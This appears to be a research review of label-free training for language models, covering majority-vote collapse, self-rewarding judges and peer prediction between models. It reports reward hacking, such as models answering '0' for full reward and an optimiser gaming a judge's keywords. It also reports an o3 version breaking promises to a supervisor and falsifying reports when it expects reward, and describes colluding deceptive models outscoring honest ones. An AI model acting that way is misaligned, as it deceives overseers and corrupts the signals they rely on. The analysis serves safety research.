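Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, training still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates. More randomness in the model's attempts also delayed it but lowered peak performance.

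The model collapsed sooner when each vote included more attempts. With 32 attempts per question it collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 within 220, while with eight or fewer it lasted the whole pass. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote pushes the model more strongly towards the majority answer, which speeds up the whole process, including the harmful part. Larger votes helped in Ding's simulations, but those measured how many questions a simple simulated model can handle, not how soon a language model collapses.

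### A model that answers "0"

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on 1,024 science questions. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. Their examples from update 846 show what the model had learned.

On one question, the model had to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a mole fraction of 0.0348. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, from 0.2 moles at 342 grams per mole, but gave 0 as its final answer. On another, it had to find the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction of $k$ times its speed. It correctly derived $\tau_0/k$ but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1 because all the other attempts at each question also ended in 0.

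*Co-rewarding* contains a similar case in mathematics. The model simplified a nested fraction to 109/33, correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then wrote that the sum was 0. In these examples the model could still solve the problem, and only the step that earned the reward had gone wrong. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues was worse, writing an essentially random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question.

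### Differences between models and subjects

The runs below all used majority votes, but their batch sizes and other settings varied, so the numbers of updates are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Training questions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Peaked at 400–600 updates, then fell | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO | Collapsed at about 1,000 updates with the best settings | He and colleagues |
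| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO | Collapsed by 200 updates | He and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | Did not collapse during the run | He and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | DAPO | Collapsed by 40 updates | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics or science | Improved and did not collapse | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improved, then collapsed after 500 updates | Rahman and colleagues |
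| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Mathematics | Got worse while its reward rose | Rahman and colleagues |

The most stable models had already received extra training in mathematics or step-by-step reasoning. Size alone did not make models more stable. Zuo and colleagues found that larger Qwen models usually gained more from short training on the test questions themselves, but in He and colleagues' longer runs, Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B.

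Rahman and colleagues then made the base version of Llama 3.2 3B more suitable for vote training by first training it on 43,500 mathematics solutions that included the full reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved its scores, and improved them more if the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Training on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not help. The researchers had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this preparation depended on ground truth, unlike the later vote training.

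The contrast between Qwen and Llama doesn't always hold. *Co-rewarding* trained the same Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH, and its MATH-500 score rose from 39.2% to 46.8% with majority-vote rewards, almost matching the 47.0% it reached with ground-truth rewards. Rahman and colleagues drew their mathematics questions from a different collection. The *Co-rewarding* scores may also come from versions saved before any collapse, since the paper reports respectable scores for vote-trained models even in settings where its training curves show them collapsing.

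### Signs of collapse in a training log

Most of the signs need no answer key:

| Measurement | What happens at collapse | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that match the vote | Jumps towards 100% | No |
| Divergence from the starting model | Jumps at about the same time | No |
| Variety of final answers across questions | Falls until nearly every question gets the same answer | No |
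| Response length | Falls under majority votes, or grows to the limit under entropy rewards | No |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Falls faster than in training with ground truth | No |
| Accuracy of the pseudo-labels | Falls, in some runs to near zero | Yes |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | Falls | Yes |

A high vote share is ambiguous on its own. When He and colleagues trained a model on only 32 questions, its answers to each question soon agreed almost completely, yet its accuracy held up. The clearest warning is the same answer appearing for more and more unrelated questions. This is easy to measure, but it means little if the questions are all yes-or-no, and it would miss the balanced but irrelevant rules that Ding observed. Response length is useful mainly in comparison. In *Co-rewarding*, models trained with ground truth wrote longer solutions as they improved, while models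 trained on votes wrote shorter ones.

Another common measurement, reward accuracy, is the share of attempts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. It can be high even when the vote is wrong. Suppose four of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, and the other 12 give various other wrong answers. The vote correctly withholds the reward from those 12, so reward accuracy is 75%. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, reward accuracy drops to zero.

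He and colleagues propose choosing which models to train by counting the updates before reward accuracy falls below 1%. In seven models, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, the drop took between 14 and 195 updates, and the models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with ground truth. The researchers say the method needs no ground truth, but their definition of reward accuracy requires an answer key. A developer without one could perhaps watch for the vote share reaching 100% instead.

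### Safeguards inside the loop

Researchers have tried several ways to stop or delay collapse without an answer key for the training questions. The table compares each method's scores with those from ordinary vote training or training with ground truth.

| Safeguard | Effect on scores | Length of test | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Kept nearly the peak score, about 75% of the final ground-truth score | 400–600 updates | Avoided by ending training |
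| At most 128 questions | Stable on AIME and AMC | 600 updates | None seen |
| Easiest third of DAPO | About equal to ground-truth training on all of DAPO | 3 passes, about 1,090 updates | Postponed beyond the test |
| Rephrased questions | MATH-500: 81.2% against 79.8% after training on MATH, 78.4% against 78.6% after DAPO | Up to about 300 updates | None seen on MATH, but not prevented on DAPO |
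| Slow-moving teacher | MATH-500: 80.6% against 78.6% after DAPO; ground truth gave 86.6% | About 300 updates | None seen |

The scores for the last two safeguards are for Qwen3-8B-Base.

**Early stopping** is the simplest safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Scores on the other tests peaked at nearly the same time, so the choice of labelled problems mattered little. This method requires a little ground truth, and it gives up whatever the model might have learned from longer training.

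**Small sets of questions** work for a different reason. In He and colleagues' experiment, every run had 600 updates of 32 questions each, so the model saw each question 600 times in a set of 32 and about 38 times in a set of 512. Despite the extra repetition, the set of 32 did not cause collapse in any of three runs, while the set of 512 caused it in all three. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when there are few questions, a model quickly settles on an answer to each, after which its votes are unanimous and stop changing it. With a steady supply of new questions, training keeps pushing the model's votes toward agreement.

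He and colleagues found the limit of 128 questions with one model and one set of problems, so it may not apply to others. Zuo and colleagues got large gains from training on the 500 questions of MATH-500, but they stopped after 10 passes. Small sets work well for preparing a model for a particular test, but they don't help a developer who wants to train on everything available.

A larger training set can work if it contains **easier questions**. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the third of DAPO questions on which its attempts had agreed most often before training. The model kept improving through three passes, well beyond the point where training on the full set had started to fail. Selecting questions by agreement requires no labels, and it gave similar results to selecting them by the model's actual success rate, which does require labels. But a model that trains only on questions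 it already answers consistently gets little practice on those where it most needs to improve.

**Rephrased questions** make agreement harder to fake. In *Co-rewarding*, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrased each question. The majority answer to the original became the pseudo-label for the rephrased version, and vice versa. On most tests, this did better than just adding the rephrased questions to the training set, so exchanging the labels seems to matter. However, a model can still earn the full reward by answering 0 to both versions, and the method did not prevent collapse on DAPO.

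**A slow-moving teacher** can vote in place of the model being trained. The teacher is a copy whose weights move a small part of the way towards the current model's after each update, about 1% at first and 0.01% by the end. Its majority answer becomes the pseudo-label, so a sudden change in the model hardly affects the labels, while steady improvement gradually makes them better. Ordinary vote training collapsed under the same conditions, so the teacher at least delayed collapse. It is unclear whether the teacher prevents collapse, because the runs lasted about 300 updates and a teacher that follows the model could eventually collapse too. Combining the teacher with rephrased questions raised the MATH-500 score by one more point, to 81.6%.

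If the teacher is frozen, its labels can't drift along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues took all their pseudo-labels from the untrained model, and training became much more stable with about the same scores. In *Co-rewarding*, however, training on DAPO with a frozen teacher gave 78.0% on MATH-500, compared with 80.6% for one that was updated during training, because the frozen teacher's labels never improved. Fixed labels are also safe only if the model keeps writing new solutions. In one experiment, He and colleagues fixed the solutions as well and made 1,024 updates from a single batch. The vote reward reached 100%, and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

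**Confidence filters** discard or discount votes with weak agreement. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour a less likely one. Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also mark some answers as wrong so that the model can learn from questions without a clear majority. RESTRAIN, an earlier method they describe, gives uncertain pseudo-labels partial weight and penalises low-confidence responses. These filters should remove many errors caused by small samples, but they let through any mistake the model makes confidently. They would also be useless after a collapse, when every attempt agrees. The closest long test of such a filter is the one on the easiest third of DAPO,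 which in effect applied a filter once, before training began.

**Path consistency** rewards depend on the reasoning as well as the final answer. He and colleagues describe CoVo (*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*) as rewarding consistency in the intermediate steps, but they did not include it among the five rewards they trained with. In principle, CoVo should catch the sucrose answer, where every step leads to 68.4 grams but the last line gives 0. It would not catch a model that applies the same wrong method every time, because each step would then support the wrong answer.

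## Training runs rewarded by the model's own written verdicts

In self-rewarding training, a model learns from its own written grades. The method can be used for essays and advice, which a majority vote cannot score. In most published runs, the answers improved over two to four rounds, at least as scored by GPT-4. The model's judging improved less, and in one run it came to grade the same answers more leniently.

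### One round of self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Each round then ran as follows:

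1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the score. The rubric adds up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If all the scores tie, the prompt is dropped.
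5. The model trains on several thousand such pairs, and the updated model does the grading in the next round.

The wording of the rubric mattered a great deal. Before the model had seen any grading examples, its scores under this rubric ranked 65.1% of answer pairs as people did. Under another five-point rubric, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, agreement was 26.6%. That is worse than guessing, presumably because tied scores counted as failures.

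Training on the pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives each answer $y$ an implied score:

$$\hat r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the current model's probability of giving the answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is a reference model's probability of giving it, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reference model is usually the version from before the round. DPO raises the implied score of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

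### Early results

Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but the first was the training on human data, so the model graded itself in only two.

| Measurement | After human data | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), scored with an answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
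| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The first row gives the main result, which comes from AlpacaEval, a test judged by GPT-4. Another model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round of training. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they increasingly preferred the later versions too. The improvement was therefore not just a quirk of GPT-4, although people may also favour longer answers.

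Most of the judge's improvement came from human-ranked grading examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-graded rounds added three more points. Yuan and colleagues measured this on a fixed set of answers that people had written and ranked, but during training the judge had to grade the model's own changing answers. They also say they did not establish whether reward hacking could occur.

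### How a judge stops being useful

One problem is that scores bunch near the top of the scale. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which also trained the judge, had successive versions of the judge grade answers from the same original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Since the model writing the answers hadn't changed, the judge had become more lenient. Leniency alone need not harm training on pairs of answers, which depends only on which answer scores higher. The judge also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, despite instructions to use whole numbers, and these preserved some distinctions. But random variation between gradings can easily exceed differences of a few hundredths of a point.

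Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and training amplifies this preference. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three self-graded training rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round but fell to 24.0% by the third, because after the first round the model was mostly learning to write more.

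Finally, the chosen and rejected answers can become too similar to teach the model anything. If $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, a DPO update is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y_w)-\nabla\ln\pi(y_l)\big].$$

The function $\sigma$ gives a weight between 0 and 1, and each $\nabla$ term is the change in the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. If the two changes are nearly the same, they nearly cancel, however sure the judge was. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers shrank as self-rewarding training went on. The paper calls the result collapse, but vanishing updates would only stop the model from learning, whereas in the collapses described earlier the model lost abilities it already had.

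The paper's remedy is to take rejected answers from a past version of the model and chosen answers from a future version. This widens the gap between the two, assuming that later answers are better. If later answers are mainly longer, the wider gap could make the model's answers lengthen even faster.

### Grading the grading

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model answers questions, grades the answers, and then judges its own grading. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and eleven verdicts on each answer. To train the judge, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare the verdicts on it in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The verdicts that did best and worst overall became a preference pair. The researchers trained the judge this way only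 in the first two rounds.

They also corrected for length when choosing answers. If the scores ranged from 3.8 to 4.8, for example, any answer scoring at least 4.4 counted as good under the setting used in the last round. The shortest of these became the chosen answer, and the longest answer scoring 4.2 or less became the rejected one. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters throughout.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding training with a similar length correction. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the scores were 29.1% and 27.3% respectively, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4 models judged both tests. Ordinary self-rewarding training did much better here than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because of the length correction or the different starting model.

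Judging the verdicts gives the model no new facts about the answers, but the method does add the researchers' knowledge that neither the order of two verdicts nor the length of an answer should decide which is better. It also introduced a bias toward higher scores. After one round of training, the model preferred the verdict with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. Training on those preferences rewards the judge for giving higher scores, which probably explains much of the rise in average scores. When two verdicts gave the same score, the model preferred the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%, even though the method swaps their order.

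An independent judge can produce worse results than the model's own grades. When the researchers replaced those grades with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a separately trained reward model, the length-controlled win rate after one round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspect that Starling's preference for long answers caused the difference.

### Judging mathematics one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with people 32% of the time when it scored whole mathematical solutions, but 88% of the time when it compared two possible next steps. In their method, the model being trained writes six candidates for each step and compares them in pairs. The best candidate becomes part of the solution and forms a preference pair with the worst.

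Qwen2.5-Math-72B was trained for three rounds on its own grades and evaluated on six mathematics tests with answer keys. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.6% when the model graded solutions step by step, but fell from 57.1% to 55.8% when it graded whole solutions. The average gives every test equal weight, however, and two of the tests, AIME and AMC, have only 70 questions between them. Eight more correct answers on those two tests account for about four-fifths of the step-by-step gain, and three questions on them account for the whole-solution decline. On the other four tests, step-by-step grading gained about 1.3 points on average and whole-solution grading gained 0.2. The smaller 7B model also did better with step-by-step grading, gaining 4.4 points compared with 1.2.

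This method uses outside information only at the start, when the model learns to judge steps from PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments on individual steps, and from explanations by OpenAI's o1. The model's solutions to the MATH problems also came to have fewer steps, 5.5 instead of 8.4 on average, but each step was 58% longer. The total length hardly changed, so the judge, which now compared individual steps, may have favoured longer ones.

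Step-by-step judging does not always help. Kenton and colleagues tried it with a separate judge and found that accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than when the judge saw whole solutions. They attribute this to the strict format, which they say left the model less capacity for reasoning. When they had the judge choose between two complete solutions, reward hacking began sooner.

### Making two internal judges agree

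A model trained with DPO can judge answers in two ways, through the grades it writes and through the implied scores $\hat r(y)$. Zhou and colleagues found that the two disagreed about which answer was better in 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as two unrelated judges would, even when the model had just trained on those pairs. The written grades were probably just guesses, since this model, Mistral-7B, was correct only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, a test with known preferred answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the model's written grading may have improved since it produced the training labels.

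The remedy penalises both disagreement between the two judges and uncertainty, since otherwise the judges could agree by calling every pair a tie. The model learns only from pairs on which the judges agree. The method also averages the written judge's verdicts over two prompts and both answer orders, and corrects for length. After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate was 24.9%, against 10.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training and 15.9% with an outside reward model. Removing any one component from the last round lowered the win rate by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so no single component explains the result.

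Agreement is useful if the judges make different mistakes. If two judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 36% of pairs and both wrong on 16%, so they will be right 69% of the time when they agree. If they make identical mistakes, the figure stays at 60%. Both judges here come from the same weights, and the penalty pushes them closer together, which could make them agree confidently on a wrong verdict. On RewardBench, however, their verdicts were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed. The method therefore makes better use of the model's existing knowledge, but it cannot correct a mistake that both judges make.

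### Labels that remember earlier verdicts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained a model only to judge, by choosing the better of two answers. Each time a pair comes up, the model writes eight verdicts, with −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The pseudo-label is the sign of

$$\text{average of the eight verdicts}+\text{average of the pair's past labels}.$$

Five verdicts for the first answer (−1 each) and three for the second (+1 each) average −0.25. If the past labels average +0.5, the label remains +1. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward, plus a small bonus if their written explanation resembles the others.

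Across five tests of judging, Qwen3-8B scored 70.9% before training and 73.5% afterwards. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and ordinary majority voting gave 71.7%. The same method without the memory of past labels scored 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. The wrong labels seem to have done little harm, since removing them and retraining changed the final score from 73.5% to 73.3%.

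Past labels make training more stable, but they can also preserve mistakes. If all of a pair's past labels are wrong, the sum only reaches zero even when all eight new verdicts are correct, and the model skips the pair. Correcting the label takes at least one more visit to the pair.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training data, although they describe the method as needing no human annotation. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's initial verdicts were correct, which left the harder pairs. A developer without such labels could not have selected them this way.

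### How far the judges moved

Several of these experiments compared the judge with an outside standard after every round. The figures are percentages of agreement:

| Judge | Compared with | Before self-grading | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Human rankings | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Human rankings | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
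| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Human rankings | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Step-by-step judge, Qwen 72B | Labels from other models | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.6 | – |

On a test using human-written answers, the Meta-Rewarding judge gained three points in two rounds and then lost them, even though the model's answers kept winning more often. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that this happened because the model's answers had become unlike those in the test. The judge did somewhat better on the original model's answers. When it picked the best and worst of them, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 64.5% of the time after four rounds, up from 55.8% for the original model. But ordinary self-rewarding training reached 64.4%, so training the judge had no lasting advantage by this measure.

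The step-by-step judge hardly changed. Its test probably lacked the hardest cases, because it included only pairs on which two other models had agreed, and Zhang and colleagues removed cases where o1 changed its verdict when the pair's order was reversed.

None of these runs lasted more than four rounds, so they cannot show whether a judge drifts further over dozens of rounds. The models are also much less capable than those of 2026, and a stronger judge might drift less.

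High agreement on a small set of examples can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose instructions researchers tuned until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. In the same system, the judge gave credit for certain keywords, and an automatic optimiser exploited this by changing an agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with them. Scores rose, although the new opening added no useful information.

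A better way to detect drift is to check the judge on the answers it is rewarding. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, using an answer key that the model never trained on. The judge gave its verdicts as probabilities, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. This is encouraging, but majority-vote training also often appeared to work for the first few hundred updates.

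### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves just like one trying to follow its developers' intentions.

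To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of a model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. For a second copy, they reversed the preferences. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use double quotation marks and the second will use single ones. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not imitate an example. In tests on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party, the method usually identified the right party.

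They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

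The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. These are the shares that broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
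| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The evidence for this trend comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker on some of them. But training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on other models. Versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on coding tests followed the grader's preferred style more than the originals did. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

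Results from Højmark and colleagues suggest extra risks for a model that grades itself, though they did not study one. A reward-seeking model normally has to infer its grader's preferences from rewards or other clues, but a model that shares its grader's weights already has much of that knowledge. Each update that changes the model's answers can also change its verdicts, so a mistake common to both can grow without an independent standard to stop it. Grading with a saved copy would keep the standard fixed, but the model being trained would still start with much the same knowledge as its judge.

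The risk may be small in the self-rewarding experiments described here, which used only a few rounds of preference training, far less than a large reinforcement learning run. Developers could test for it by giving two copies of a self-grading model opposite beliefs about what the judge rewards, then checking whether each copy's answers shift toward what it believes is rewarded.

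## Tests of peer prediction between language models

Peer prediction can often distinguish an honest language model from a deceptive one, even when the scoring model is far smaller than both. It has also restored most of the accuracy of a model that researchers had trained to deceive. But its theoretical guarantee covers only cases where a single participant starts lying, and in one test with four participants, the liars scored higher once two participants lied. A related method, in which a single model chooses labels that predict one another, nearly matched training on correct labels. Other researchers later had trouble reproducing it, and much simpler methods did almost as well.

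### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps another model guess what other participants said. The participant being scored is the source, another participant who answered the same question is the target, and a separate model, usually a small one, is the expert. The score is

$$\ln \Pr(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\ln\Pr(\text{target's answer}),$$

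where both probabilities come from the expert. The expert first reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the source's answer to it. A program records the probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer, word for word, and repeats the process without the source's answers. Each participant is scored against all the others.

Suppose the question is how many zeros 100! ends in, and the expert gives these made-up probabilities:

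| What the expert has read | Target says 24 | Target says 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 30% | 50% |
| A source arguing for 24 | 60% | 25% |
| A source arguing for 20 | 15% | 75% |

If the target's answer was 24, a source that argued for 24 scores $\ln(0.60/0.30)$, or 0.69, and a source that argued for 20 scores −0.69. If the target's answer was 20, a source that argued for 24 scores −0.69, and a source that argued for 20 scores $\ln(0.75/0.50)$, or 0.41. Agreement on 20 scores lower than agreement on 24 because the expert had already assigned 20 a higher probability.

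The hope is that well-informed answers are better predictors of other answers. Slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* illustrate this with a circle that rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The rolling circle turns four times, but the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that others will say three, while someone who believes it is three has no reason to expect four. In the scheme itself, however, the source only answers the question, and the expert has to infer what others might get wrong. The expert in the table fails to do this, since it assigns a lower probability to 20 after reading a correct argument.

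### Two theorems about honesty

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely each combination of private answers is. It is then an equilibrium for participants to give their real answers and experts their real probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. In the proof, an honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer cannot increase mutual information. But as under the earlier payment rules, a group that swaps "true" and "false" does as well as an honest one if the expert knows about the swap.

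The second theorem allows priors to differ, provided that everyone's prior comes from the same population and the differences are limited. With probability $1-\delta$, nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying alone if the number of participants $n$ and the number of experts $m$ are both at least

$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\ln\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

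Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, $L_0$ limits how much priors can disagree, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. With $I_0=L_0=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and four possible answers, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the figure rises to about 1.6 million. Smaller groups may well be enough, but the theorem provides little information about the main training experiment, which had four participants and one expert.

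### Repairing a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on 85 subjects and used the answer key only to measure accuracy. They first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama answer each question, with one instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. They then paired the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Training on 120,000 of these preference pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs chosen by an ordinary judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

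This was a favourable test because three of the four copies of the model were honest. The preferred answers could come from those copies, so training only had to restore knowledge the model had before it was corrupted. The same training had little effect on an uncorrupted Llama model, so it remains unclear whether peer prediction can make an ordinary model more truthful.

### Small experts and large participants

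Surprisingly, the researchers found that a weaker expert can be better at detecting deception. They gave copies of one model either honest or deceptive instructions and checked how well the scores distinguished the two. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 0.135 to 7 billion. An ordinary judge, which graded each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

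Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can solve the problem itself gains little from reading the source's answer. A weak expert must rely on it, so an honest answer helps a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly. The researchers found the same trend with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, and with participants from different model families.

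Model size does not fully explain the results. In tests with one honest and one deceptive participant, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest one higher on 79% of questions when both participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B. An expert with 7 billion parameters did so on 81% of questions when the participants had 1.5 billion, but an expert with 3 billion did so on only 44% when the participants had 7 billion.

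Honest mistakes are harder to detect than deliberate lies. These are the correlations between an answer's score and whether it was right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
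| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The paper attributes the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but this explains only part of the problem. If half the answers were right and the scores followed a bell curve, a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with the label. The paper's explanation also doesn't account for why wrong answers tended to score higher with the largest expert. The paper recommends choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, so in practice the method needs some ground truth.

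Scores averaged over whole subjects are more reliable. In a test with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones generally scored higher, and the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50. The correlation was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction seems to work best in subjects where answer keys are easiest to get. A run also takes 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge.

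### Several participants lying together

Neither theorem considers participants who start lying at the same time. Suppose four participants answer the question about zeros. Honest ones say 24 and liars say 20, and the expert's probabilities are as before. Adding up each participant's scores against the other three gives:

| Number of liars | Score of each honest participant | Score of each liar |
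|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.08 | – |
| 1 | +0.69 | −2.08 |
| 2 | −0.69 | −0.98 |
| 3 | −2.08 | +0.12 |
| 4 | – | +1.22 |

If all four say 20, anyone who switches to 24 alone goes from +1.22 to −2.08, so lying together is also stable. All four still score higher if they are all honest, but a less expected lie could change that. Suppose they agree to add 17 to the true answer and say 41, and the expert gives 41 a 1% chance before reading a source and a 50% chance afterwards. Each would score 3.91 per target, or 11.7 in total. The first theorem excludes this case because it assumes the experts know everyone's strategy, and an expert who knew the rule would find 41 no more surprising than 24. The three earlier examples might reveal a simple habit, such as always answering "true", but a small expert could easily miss a rule like this one.

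The paper's appendix reports tests with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, of which one, two or three were instructed to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest copies scored higher than one or two deceptive copies, but results with three were mixed. The appendix also compares each copy's score with the score it would have received if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. With the smaller expert, a copy scored higher on average by being honest, however many of the others were deceptive. That comparison is relevant to training a single participant, but a developer ranking several models relies on their actual scores.

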